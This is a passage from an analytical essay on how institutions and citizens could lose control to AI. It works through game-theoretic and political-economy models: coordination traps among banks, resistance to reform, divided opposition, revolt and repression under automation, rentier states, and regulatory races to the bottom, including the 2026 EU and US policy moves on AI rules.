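Bursztyn and colleagues describe the trap as similar to a prisoner's dilemma, and their TikTok figures fit that description for some users. When other participants had been asked to leave, 72% of users still wanted payment to do so. Since 60% would pay for everyone to leave, at least 32% must belong to both groups. These users want TikTok gone but would stay even if many others left. When leaving alone, 92% wanted payment. For the difference, about a fifth of users, the choice depends on what others do,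 as in a coordination game. The true share is probably larger, since many users outside the study would have stayed on the platform.

A regulator could ask institutions similar questions. A bank is in a coordination game if it would need compensation to bring back its loan officers alone, but would do so without compensation if all its rivals did too. If it would need compensation in both cases, it is not in a coordination game. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would nevertheless pay for a rule requiring every bank to bring them back.

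### Reforms that fail although most would gain

Institutions that can vote on a common rule don't have to guess what the others will do, but they may still reject a reform that would benefit most of them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) attributes this to uncertainty about who the winners will be.

Suppose a hundred hospitals vote on a rule that would return treatment decisions from AI to doctors. Sixty would gain 3 each and forty would lose 2 each, so the net gain is 100. Forty-five hospitals know that they would gain. The other fifty-five know that fifteen of them would gain and forty would lose, but not which, so each expects to lose (40 × 2 − 15 × 3)/55, or about 0.64. All fifty-five vote against the rule, and it fails.

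If a government imposed the rule for a trial year, sixty hospitals would discover they were better off and would vote to keep it. Voters can repeal a bad reform that passes by mistake once its losers know who they are, but nobody learns who would gain from a good reform that never passes. Promising to compensate the losers could help, but once the rule is in force, the sixty winners have the votes to break that promise.

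Fear of the next reform can block this one even when everybody knows exactly who would gain. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, study groups in which each arrangement determines who has the power to change it. In one of their examples, a ruling elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one, but a constitution would give the middle class enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least. The elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy. A hospital could be in the same position:

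| Arrangement | Directors' payoff | Doctors' payoff | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides all cases | 4 | 1 | Directors |
| Doctors decide difficult cases | 6 | 3 | Doctors |
| Doctors decide all cases | 2 | 5 | Doctors |

The doctors and the directors both prefer the second arrangement to the first. But the doctors would use their new power to move to the third, which gives the directors a payoff of only 2, so farsighted directors stay with AI. At a discount rate of 10% a year, they would accept the change only if they expected the second arrangement to last at least seven years. Short-sighted directors would accept it at once, even though short-term thinking is usually blamed for keeping bad arrangements in place.

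In both models, the existing arrangement is hard to change, so the same obstacles could also have stopped institutions from ceding control. These obstacles favour AI only if ceding control needs less agreement than taking it back. That seems likely in many cases. A hospital's managers can hand over one decision at a time on their own authority, but if hospitals depend on one another's systems, taking control back may require a rule for all of them.

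### Why the people harmed might not unite

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model two groups, people who have already lost work to AI and people who will lose it later. If the second group supported the first now, both would have a better chance of restricting AI to uses that assist people. Park and Tegmark use the model to examine when it is rational for the second group to wait instead.

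Suppose a movement split into m parts opposes a side with n parts and s times the movement's total strength. They fight one battle at a time, and the movement wins each with probability 1/(1 + sm/n), so splitting into more parts lowers its chance in every battle. The movement prevails once its wins exceed its losses by n, and is beaten once its losses exceed its wins by m. Uniting (m = 1) therefore improves its chance in each battle, but means it is beaten if it loses the first one.

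Uniting costs each member c now, and victory brings each a benefit of b every year afterwards. A member who discounts the future at rate r supports unity if

(b/c) × (increase in the chance of winning)/(e^r − 1)

is at least 1. The table uses n = 10 and r = 0.1.

| Opponents' relative strength, s | Chance of winning if split in two | Chance if united | Highest cost worth paying, in years of benefit |
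|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 90% | 0 |
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.05% | 0.005 |

Unity is the best strategy here only if the opponent is at least about 2.5 times as strong as the movement. If s is really 5, members who believe it is 1 will think unity is unnecessary, which Park and Tegmark call complacency, and members who believe it is 20 will think it is futile, which they call defeatism. Members may also be myopic (at r = 0.5, the highest acceptable cost falls from 3.2 to 0.5), underestimate what they stand to lose, or expect to benefit from the other side's victory.

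Every member has a veto in the model, so one member who misjudges the situation and refuses can block unity. If each of ten members independently has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one refuses is 65%. A member who expects someone else to refuse also gains nothing by agreeing, so universal refusal is an equilibrium even when every member would prefer unity.

Real movements seldom need unanimous consent, so they are easier to form than those in the model. But without a veto, members could let others carry the burden and still share in the victory, and the model omits this temptation.

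The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Park and Tegmark describe how digital artists disagreed in 2022 about whether image generators threatened them, and how a year later the generators had improved enough to take many artists' income. They also describe how the packaging industry set up Keep America Beautiful, whose campaigns against littering divided people who wanted to clean up waste from those who wanted companies to produce less of it. They quote statements by AI leaders that could encourage complacency or defeatism, but acknowledge that the statements don't prove intent to divide opponents.

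### When talking helps

Better communication can't restore control when ceding it is a dominant strategy, as in the original dilemma. But in the coordination game, one bank's promise to keep control is enough to change what the other does, if the other believes it.

Whether the other bank should believe the promise depends on whether a bank that plans to cede would gain by making it. With the payoffs in this section's first table, a bank that cedes gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. But suppose ceding gives a bank 4 when its rival keeps control, because the faster bank can take some of the rival's customers. Keeping control together is still an equilibrium, since each bank gets 5 and would get only 4 by switching to ceding. However, a bank that plans to cede now gets 4 instead of 3 if it persuades its rival to keep control, so it would make the same promise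 as an honest bank.

Farrell and Saloner found that talking solves the problem when firms turn out to want the same thing, but can make them more likely to stay with the old standard when their preferences differ. Whether talking helps can also change over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, an assurance that would not work early on might work once the risk has grown.

A promise is more convincing if making it insincerely would waste money, as with the bids in the auction experiment. A bank that pays for a five-year training scheme for loan officers wastes most of the money if it then leaves its lending to software. Its rivals can see the scheme and have more reason to trust it than to trust a press release.

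## Would a state that does not need its citizens' work still answer to them?

The banks that keep using software they dislike would all like to go back, but a state funded by taxes from AI may not, because the people who run it could be better off neglecting everyone else. Whether citizens can prevent this depends on what they can still threaten or withhold.

### Why rulers share power

In works published between 2000 and 2006, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained democracy as a bargain that rulers strike under the threat of revolt. In the simplest version of their model, an elite receives a share θ of national income and the citizens receive the rest, 1 − θ. A revolt permanently destroys a share μ of income and leaves the citizens what remains, 1 − μ. The citizens therefore gain by revolting when θ is greater than μ.

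Suppose national income is 100 a year, of which the elite gets 60 and the citizens get 40. A revolt would cut income to 50 a year, all of which would go to the citizens. The elite would be left with nothing, so it would rather pay the citizens 10 a year to stay peaceful.

The citizens may not believe this offer. A revolt needs an unusual moment, such as a lost war or a financial crisis, when many people are ready to act at once. Afterward, the elite has no reason to keep paying. Suppose such a moment comes each year with probability q, the elite pays T only in those years, and the citizens discount the future by 10% a year. Revolting now gives them 50 a year, worth 550 in total. Staying peaceful is worth 440 + T(1 + 10q). If they can revolt every year, a payment of 10 is enough, but if they can revolt in only one year out of ten, the elite must hand over 55 of its 60 each time. If the chance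 comes less than once in twelve years, even paying all 60 won't prevent a revolt.

The elite then needs to make a promise it can't take back when the danger is over. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote is such a promise. If voters can take 15 from the elite every year, staying peaceful is worth 605 to them, and the elite keeps 45 instead of nothing.

Promises to share the gains from AI later have the same problem. Suppose the citizens expect automated policing to make this their last chance to revolt, so q is zero. A basic income that the elite pays only while it feels threatened is then worth at most 60 to the citizens, who would need 110 not to revolt.

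### AI could strengthen or weaken the threat

In the simplest version of the model, the elite has to concede θ − μ, or nothing if μ is larger. AI could raise θ, because more income would go to the owners of machines, and μ, because automated police would make a revolt more destructive.

| | θ | μ | Citizens' income if peaceful | After a revolt | Elite must concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 30% | 60 | 70 | 10 |
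| AI raises capital income | 70% | 30% | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| AI also automates policing | 70% | 80% | 30 | 20 | 0 |

AI could also lower μ, the share of the economy that a revolt destroys. A revolt that stops people from working destroys much of an economy that runs on their work, but data centres and automated factories could keep producing for new owners. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether citizens will gain or lose bargaining power until we know which effect is largest.

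Higher wages wouldn't necessarily make revolt less attractive, because the elite's wealth may grow even faster. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages. A technology that reduced this share could therefore make workers richer. The paper still warns of dangers to democratic government if workers own little capital.

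### Paying citizens or repressing them

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) adds automation to a model of this kind. Each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is when deciding whether to join a revolt, which succeeds if enough workers join. The regime's chance of survival is proportional to workers' income divided by owners' income, because well-paid workers have more to lose and a successful revolt brings a larger reward when owners are rich.

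Each firm ignores how its own automation affects the risk of revolt, so firms automate more than owners as a group would like. A state that serves only the owners would limit automation. If it has no other means of preventing revolt, it chooses the level that maximises total wages, as if it cared only about workers. This is because owners' expected income is their income multiplied by the chance of survival, and that chance is inversely proportional to their income, so their income cancels out and only the workers' income remains.

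In this model, the state stops answering to its citizens once it can use repression. Suppose national income is 100 and repression costs 20, leaving a 5% chance of a successful revolt. The state can instead tax everyone and spend the money on public services, which workers value at three times their cost but lose if they join a revolt. Taking part in a successful revolt is worth four times the owners' income per worker. The table takes the degree of automation as given, although the state in the model would also adjust it.

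| Workers' share of income | Best tax rate | Chance of survival with public services | Owners' expected income with public services | With repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 94% | 23 | 19 |
| 40% | 42% | 63% | 22 | 38 |
| 0% | 50% | 38% | 19 | 76 |

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, workers have less to lose as automation advances and the state has to spend more to keep them peaceful, while repression always costs the same share of output. They show that an economy can start with redistribution and switch to repression once it has accumulated enough capital, even if firms can create new tasks for people. The model leaves out the possibility that AI makes repression cheaper, which would make the switch happen sooner. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites some evidence for this possibility. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China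 buy facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helps them suppress further unrest.

Owners may also turn against an existing democracy. In a fully automated economy with the numbers above, a coup followed by repression would give them an expected payoff of 76, so they would prefer a coup if voters taxed away more than 24% of their income. If repression cost 5 instead of 20, they would prefer a coup at any tax above about 10%.

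Owners can sometimes do better by accepting a tax than by repressing revolt. If taking part in a successful revolt were worth only half of the owners' income per worker, a weaker threat than the paper considers, a tax of 17% would prevent revolt and leave the owners 83. Historically, states have used both repression and compensation. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the Mexican state repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. The Brazilian state combined the two when farm workers protested in the 1990s.

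### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

A government may neglect its citizens because it gains little from their success. Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. A *rentier state* lives on income from a resource instead of taxes on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to educate them or keep them healthy. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies will face the same incentives once AI can replace workers. They want developers to spread AI tools that keep people economically useful, and governments to bring institutions closer to citizens. They doubt that institutional reforms alone would last.

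The evidence on oil is disputed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could reduce demands for a say in government by taxing little and spending freely, and could afford strong security forces. He also suggested that oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to go with democracy.

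Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons don't establish a cause. A dictatorship may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that growing dependence on oil and minerals made countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

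If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. Private companies receive them first, and a government that taxes those profits may come to depend on the companies instead of its citizens. It may still depend on its citizens as consumers. Agrawal and Fox, in *The Smarter State?*, expect AI to shift tax bases towards consumption, and a state that relies on sales taxes needs people with money to spend. But as Carvalho points out, such taxes raise little if most people have lost their incomes.

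Norway shows that a country can become rich from oil and stay democratic. It adopted its constitution in 1814 and had universal suffrage by 1913, long before it discovered its first large oil field in 1969. It now saves much of its oil revenue in a public fund. Today's democracies also built their institutions before AI. But Norway still needed its citizens to pay taxes, mostly from work outside the oil industry, and to staff the police and the army. Oil can replace tax revenue, but AI could also replace the work of taxpayers, police officers and soldiers. Norway's success and Haber and Menaldo's finding are therefore less reassuring about AI than they look.

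### Fewer people with influence

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson considers which people large organisations need, distinguishing "networkers", who process information and so could work from home during the pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to look after things in person. In the nineteenth century, motors replaced muscles, while fast communication made human brains more useful. A growing share of people became networkers in the twentieth century, and Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread.

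AI could reverse the trend, because it can learn to do the work that networkers do online. Administration would become cheaper, and a smaller number of people could direct larger organisations. Myerson warns that this could concentrate power worldwide and undermine political institutions unless people reinforce their local foundations. Myerson also proposes taxing AI to subsidise education, since workers and employers would otherwise have less reason to invest in human skills.

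The caretakers might keep some bargaining power for longer. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work. Until machines can do their jobs, the technicians who maintain power lines can still shut down a data centre by striking. Local governments could also bargain with their control over land and building permits. Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026), in *AI Needs a Grange*, propose the American agrarian movement as a model for giving local communities a say in decisions about AI.

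Carvalho explores a worst case, which the essay calls a "tail risk". In this scenario, competition with China leads the US government to exempt AI developers from regulation, finance them and protect their secrets. The developers use these advantages to buy energy suppliers, chip makers and the companies that apply AI, until they control much of the world economy. They can then pressure a country by cutting off its AI services, much as workers can by striking.

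In the same scenario, the rich stop depending on other people. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and buys what it needs. It could instead use the factory to build robots that grow its food and run its household, leaving no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho argues that such an elite would have no incentive to pay for a basic income. People who look forward to a life of leisure supported by machines assume that democracy will survive.

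Carvalho suggests three remedies:

- **Competition policy** would limit how much of the economy any person or company controls. Market shares can understate this control. Someone can buy 51% of a company worth $100 billion and have it buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each. If each of those does the same with ten companies worth $1 billion, the buyer controls companies worth $300 billion with a claim to only about 30% of their profits.
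- **Sortition** would fill some seats in the legislature, and some minor offices, with citizens chosen at random. They might know less than elected politicians, but they would be less likely to belong to the elite.
- **Sovereign AI** would give other democracies their own advanced systems, so that they don't depend on American companies for work, tax revenue and defence.

Competition policy doesn't solve the whole problem, because the elite would stop needing workers even if many companies sold AI. Sovereign AI could make the problem worse inside a country, because a government that owned its AI would receive the revenue directly, as oil states do. Sortition addresses citizens' influence most directly, but an elite that no longer fears citizens could abolish it along with elections.

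### Why the outcome could last

Citizens' loss of influence could last because they can't reverse it themselves, and the rulers who can have no reason to. Better communication wouldn't help, because the two sides want different things.

The outcome could also persist after AI profits collapse. Suppose θ falls from 70% back to 40%, but the automated police remain and μ stays at 80%. The elite now concedes nothing, although it had to concede 10 before AI, when its share of income was the same.

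But even an effective police state might not last forever. With a 5% chance of a successful revolt each year, it has an even chance of falling within 14 years. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, reaching even odds would take almost 700 years. Whether repression can last for centuries therefore depends on how close to zero AI could bring this risk.

The models treat the elite as a single player, but its members may fear one another more than they fear the citizens. Carvalho notes that elections can let rival factions share power, and that citizens may need the support of one of those factions. Factions that expect to lose power someday have a reason to keep elections going, unless AI lets one of them defeat the others permanently.

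### Voters who act before they lose their leverage

Citizens of democracies already have the vote, and most still do work that others need. They could use this leverage before it weakens. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future*, the American midterm elections of November 2026 exposed growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision of the future.

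Two formal models suggest how much automation voters might choose. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) finds that when wealth is more concentrated than labour, majority voting leads to less automation than the competitive market, which maximises output. Votes proportional to wealth could lead to too much automation. Greater concentration of wealth strengthens both effects. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Roy and Saha in which voters end up with either full automation and redistribution or moderate automation without redistribution.

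Voters could also avoid provoking a coup by taxing less. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, they always set the highest tax they can collect. If they foresaw the coup in the example, they could keep the tax at 24%, and the owners would have no reason to overthrow democracy. This works only if owners trust later voters to show the same restraint, and the highest safe tax falls as repression gets cheaper.

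Giving citizens shares in AI companies would lower θ while their votes still count. But shares have value only while courts and police protect them, and an elite with its own automated police could seize them. So voters would also need to keep some control over force, for example by requiring human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving each citizen a secret key to part of the nation's computing power, which would run only as long as the citizen kept authorising it. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour, provided nobody could bypass the keys.

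The main difficulty with acting early is finding a majority. People who expect to keep their jobs may see little reason to support such measures, as in Park and Tegmark's model of a divided opposition. Support would grow as more of them lost their jobs, but each job lost would also leave citizens with less labor to withhold.

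## Do governments compete away their own power to regulate?

Voters can protect their influence only if their government is free to act on their wishes. A government also needs that freedom to tax automation, impose liability for AI errors or require human review of loans. But if one country adopts such a rule alone, firms and investment may move to countries without it. If every government holds back for that reason, none regulates, although each has the legal right to and would prefer that all did. Economists and lawyers call this a *race to the bottom*. Governments in such a race keep their formal authority over firms but lose some of their real authority.

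### Why two governments tax too little

Economists modelled competition over taxes before competition over regulation. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, modelled identical regions that share a fixed stock of capital, which moves freely to wherever it earns most after tax. John Wilson published a similar model in the same year.

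Suppose two countries have 100 units of capital each and pay for public services by taxing every unit. A country loses 5 units to its neighbour for every euro by which its tax per unit exceeds the neighbour's. Its citizens own its land and half of all the capital. The first euro of public spending is worth 2 euros to them, and the value of each additional euro falls steadily to 1 euro when spending reaches 500 euros. If both countries charge 5 euros per unit, each raises 500 euros and spends as much as its citizens would want.

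Country A now cuts its tax to 4. It attracts 5 units of capital and raises 420 in revenue. Its citizens lose services they valued at 86, but their private income rises by 101 because they pay less tax and the new capital makes their land more productive. The table shows the change in each country's welfare compared with when both tax at 5, with A's listed first.

| | B charges 5 | B charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
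| **A charges 5** | 0, 0 | −24, 15 |
| **A charges 4** | 15, −24 | −10, −10 |

The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they can choose any tax, they end up at about 3.8. They don't go to zero because the services they would have to give up become more valuable as the tax falls.

In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model there are many small regions, and each stops raising its tax when another euro of public services is worth

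1/(1 − Tφ/K),

where T is the tax, K is the region's capital and φ is the capital it expects to lose if it raises the tax by 1. In the example, φ rises from 5 to 10 when there are very many countries. The tax then falls to 2.9, and each government turns down services worth 1.41 for every 1 they would cost.

If all the regions raised their taxes together, capital would have nowhere better to go, so it would stay and its owners would earn less after tax. In Parry's description of the externality, a higher tax in one region costs that region more than it costs the whole group, because the capital that leaves benefits the regions that receive it.

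Exaggerated fear of losing capital can be enough to keep taxes low. If the two governments wrongly believed they would lose 10 units instead of 5, they would charge 2.9 instead of 3.8. Because both would still charge the same tax, no capital would move, and neither would discover its mistake.

### When competition produces good rules

In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, governments tax too little only because they have to tax capital, which can move elsewhere. If they could charge every resident a fixed amount instead, they would leave capital untaxed and provide the right level of services.

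Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab extended this idea to regulation in 1988. In their model, many small communities of identical workers compete for capital and choose their own pollution standards. Suppose a small country considers requiring people to review loan decisions, which would drive away some capital and lower total wages by 200. Residents adopt the rule if it is worth 300 to them, but not if it is worth 100. Both decisions are right because the residents bear the whole cost and get the whole benefit.

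The result depends on several conditions. If the capital that leaves had been paying 150 in tax, the country would reject the rule worth 300, even though other countries would collect that tax instead. It would also reject the rule if 200 of the benefit went to people abroad. And if the government serves its own budget or a few large employers, residents' interests don't determine whether it adopts the rule.

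The legal scholar Richard Revesz used this kind of model in 1992 to challenge the usual case for federal environmental law in the United States. He argued that states competing for industry resemble firms competing for customers, and that such competition need not lead to bad results. He added that a federal pollution standard wouldn't end harmful competition where it exists, because states could compete through lower taxes or weaker safety rules instead. In a 1996 reply to such critiques, Swire argued that competition among states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards.

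Oates and Schwab's conditions fit some AI rules much better than others. Residents bear most of the consequences of how local hospitals use AI. But if a country lets its developers build a system that nobody can control, people everywhere share the danger. In that case, there is no reason to expect competition between governments to produce good rules.

### Taxes and company charters

Corporate tax rates have fallen as the theory predicts, from a worldwide average of about 40% in 1980 to about 23% in the early 2020s. Yet corporate tax revenue has not fallen as a share of rich countries' income, partly because governments abolished deductions while they cut rates and partly because profits grew. Governments lost much of their freedom to set a high rate, even though they kept the revenue.

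In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to limit tax competition by setting a minimum rate of 15% for multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a country taxes such a company's profits at only 5%, another country, usually the one where the company has its headquarters, can collect the other 10%. The low-tax country then has a reason to raise its own rate and collect that money itself, so the agreement can work even if some countries never join.

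The largest economy was able to weaken the agreement on a global minimum tax. The United States withdrew its support in 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main top-up taxes. These groups must still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits they earn there.

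Competition for company charters comes closer to a complete race. An American company can register in any state without moving any employees. New Jersey attracted many of the largest companies in the 1890s with permissive rules and low fees, and Delaware copied its law. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's rules, and companies went to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the changes within a few years, but the companies did not come back. Delaware's rules now govern most large American companies. When some of them threatened to leave in 2025, the state made it harder for shareholders to sue those who control a company.

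Researchers disagree about whether Delaware's rules leave investors worse off. But New Jersey's failure shows that a government sometimes can't reverse a race alone, even if it returns to its old policy.

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviews research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking, and explains why such cases are unusual. A race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules in order to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux find that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Corporate charters easily meet both conditions, because moving a charter requires only paperwork and the fees pay for a large part of Delaware's budget. A steelworks has to stay near its customers, suppliers and workers, so environmental rules that are slightly cheaper to follow elsewhere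 rarely justify moving.

### Do American states relax environmental rules?

American states enforce many federal environmental laws themselves, so they can attract industry by inspecting less often without changing any law. If they are racing to the bottom, we would expect a state to relax enforcement when its rivals are more lenient, but not to tighten it when they are stricter.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested this with yearly data on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to their competitors for investment, but not in this asymmetric way. Konisky's doctoral thesis, which also drew on a survey of state regulators, found that some states weaken their efforts under competition while others strengthen them.

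*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a later study by Konisky and Woods, followed the enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules over 35 years and did find the asymmetric pattern. For mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. Konisky's work therefore no longer supports only the sceptical side, and the 2007 study may have covered too short a period to detect a race. But federal minimum standards remained in force, so we can't tell from these data how far states would have gone without them.

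Some states have also limited their own power. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, found that competition between states for business helped spread laws that forbid a state's environmental agency to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Regulators who later want stricter rules must first persuade the legislature to restore the agency's formal authority. These laws go further than Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, in which governments can raise taxes again whenever they like.

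### When strict rules spread

Competition can also push standards up. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described how car makers that had to meet California's strict emission limits had reasons to accept similar limits elsewhere. This became known as the *California effect*. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later used the term *Brussels effect* for the European Union's influence on firms outside its borders.

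Suppose a company would spend 5 to make the products it sells outside Europe comply with European rules, and 8 to make a separate version for those markets. It follows the European rules everywhere. It may then ask other governments to adopt them, so that its competitors have the same costs. Bradford notes that rules spread this way only if the market is large, its government can enforce strict rules, customers can't easily move away, and making separate versions is costly or impractical.

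The evidence from environmental policy is encouraging. Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'* compared standards in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top, with governments seeking international harmonisation when competition was imminent. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* describes a continuing debate about whether such races raise or lower standards. Rules can also converge in the middle. According to *The Race to the Middle* (2025), American states often adopt mainstream rules, partly because companies want rules they already know and unusual ones may provoke federal intervention.

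Rules that keep people in charge of decisions are less likely to spread through the Brussels effect than rules about how AI models are built. Training an advanced model is expensive, so a developer may well train one model that meets the strictest safety rules and sell it everywhere. But a bank can easily have loan officers make lending decisions in Paris and leave them to software in Singapore.

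### Europe postpones its rules

Most of the rules for high-risk systems in Europe's AI Act, including the duty of human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European bank that wants software to decide on loans has at least another year before the oversight rules can stop it.

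The delay can also have effects after it ends. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to bring products to market early.

Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time. They did not cite a rival country as a reason for the new dates. However, the European Commission presented its original proposal as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the burden of regulation. It is plausible that foreign competition influenced the decision, but unlike the lateness of the standards, this is undocumented.

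The changes weaken some rules and strengthen others. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support this. But the same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Even if this is a race to the bottom, Europe has so far mostly delayed its rules instead of abolishing them.

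### Washington against the states

ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* reports that 38 American states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. If the states were in a race to the bottom with each other, we would expect the opposite. The pressure to remove these measures comes from the federal government, which suggests a race between countries. President Donald Trump warned that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race."

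Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to a race with adversaries for supremacy. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. But the order also cites objections that would apply even if China had no AI industry, namely to fifty different sets of rules and to what it calls ideological bias in AI models. Fear of a rival is one stated reason for the policy, but the order doesn't show whether the administration would have acted differently without that fear.

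Colorado shows how hard it is to tell why a government changes its AI rules. Governor Jared Polis signed a broad AI law in 2024 but said publicly that he worried about its effect on the technology industry. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department later challenged the law in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies on giving people notice, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. Fear of losing companies, fear of losing in court and the cost of complying could each explain the change.

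Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI rules. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. It would also have required large developers to address catastrophic risks. By November, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was proposing a federal minimum instead. Broadband Breakfast explains that states could keep stricter rules, but the federal minimum would replace weaker ones. Such a minimum would limit a race to the bottom between states. A federal law that forbids stricter rules would have the same effect on every state as the environmental laws Woods studied, whether or not the state wanted it.

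### What leaders say about their rivals

In November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), in Hürriyet Daily News, gives the same sentence with "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters because a government could reject international rules and still regulate its own companies strictly. Hürriyet Daily News also reports that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

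At the same talks, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China is the rival American officials cite most often. Xi's statement makes it harder to assume that China would refuse binding limits, though it doesn't prove that China would accept them.

Rivalry had meanwhile led the United States to regulate more in another area. Business Standard reports that the Commerce Department had just issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries to get an American licence before giving customers access to advanced AI chips. The aim was to keep computing power from China. Competition between states can weaken rules that protect a country's citizens from its own AI while strengthening rules that hold back its rivals.

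Britain has chosen to seek international agreement on AI before legislating at home. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published a call by Andy Burnham for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach such an agreement. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A government that feared losing its AI companies would choose this order, but so would one that thought a British law could do little about models built abroad.

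### How complete were past races?

| Case | What moves | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American company charters | Registration on paper | Nearly complete: one small state's rules govern most large companies |
| Corporate tax rates | Profits and investment | Partial: a long fall, then a minimum rate with an exemption for American groups |
| Environmental enforcement by US states | Factories and mines | Partial: some weakening, with federal minimum standards in place |
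| Environmental standards in 24 countries | Mostly traded goods | The opposite: standards rose |

Governments lost the most control where firms could escape a rule at little cost and keep their customers. AI partly fits this pattern. A bank can send loan applications to software in another country within a fraction of a second, which is even easier than moving a charter, but its borrowers stay where they are. If a government applies its rules to decisions about its residents, wherever the software runs, it can enforce them on any bank that wants those residents' business. A tax on automation inside a country is easier to escape, because a company can move the automated work abroad and sell the results back.

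Regulatory competition is worse for AI than for taxation because even a short race could leave lasting damage. A government that has taxed too little for ten years can still raise the rate and collect the money. But a rule requiring people to review loans may come too late if banks have dismissed their loan officers and nobody has trained new ones.

Military value could make the race harder to stop. In the tax example, each country stops at 3.8 because it would lose more in services than it gained by cutting further. A government that expects to lose a war if it falls behind may see no such stopping point, and losing access to a large consumer market is a weak threat against a foreign army. But few civilian rules affect military strength much. Requiring a person to approve mortgages doesn't make a country easier to defeat, so governments could keep such rules while competing over weapons.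 They are less likely to do so if they treat all of AI as a single race, as Trump's executive order does.

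## What could make keeping control an equilibrium?

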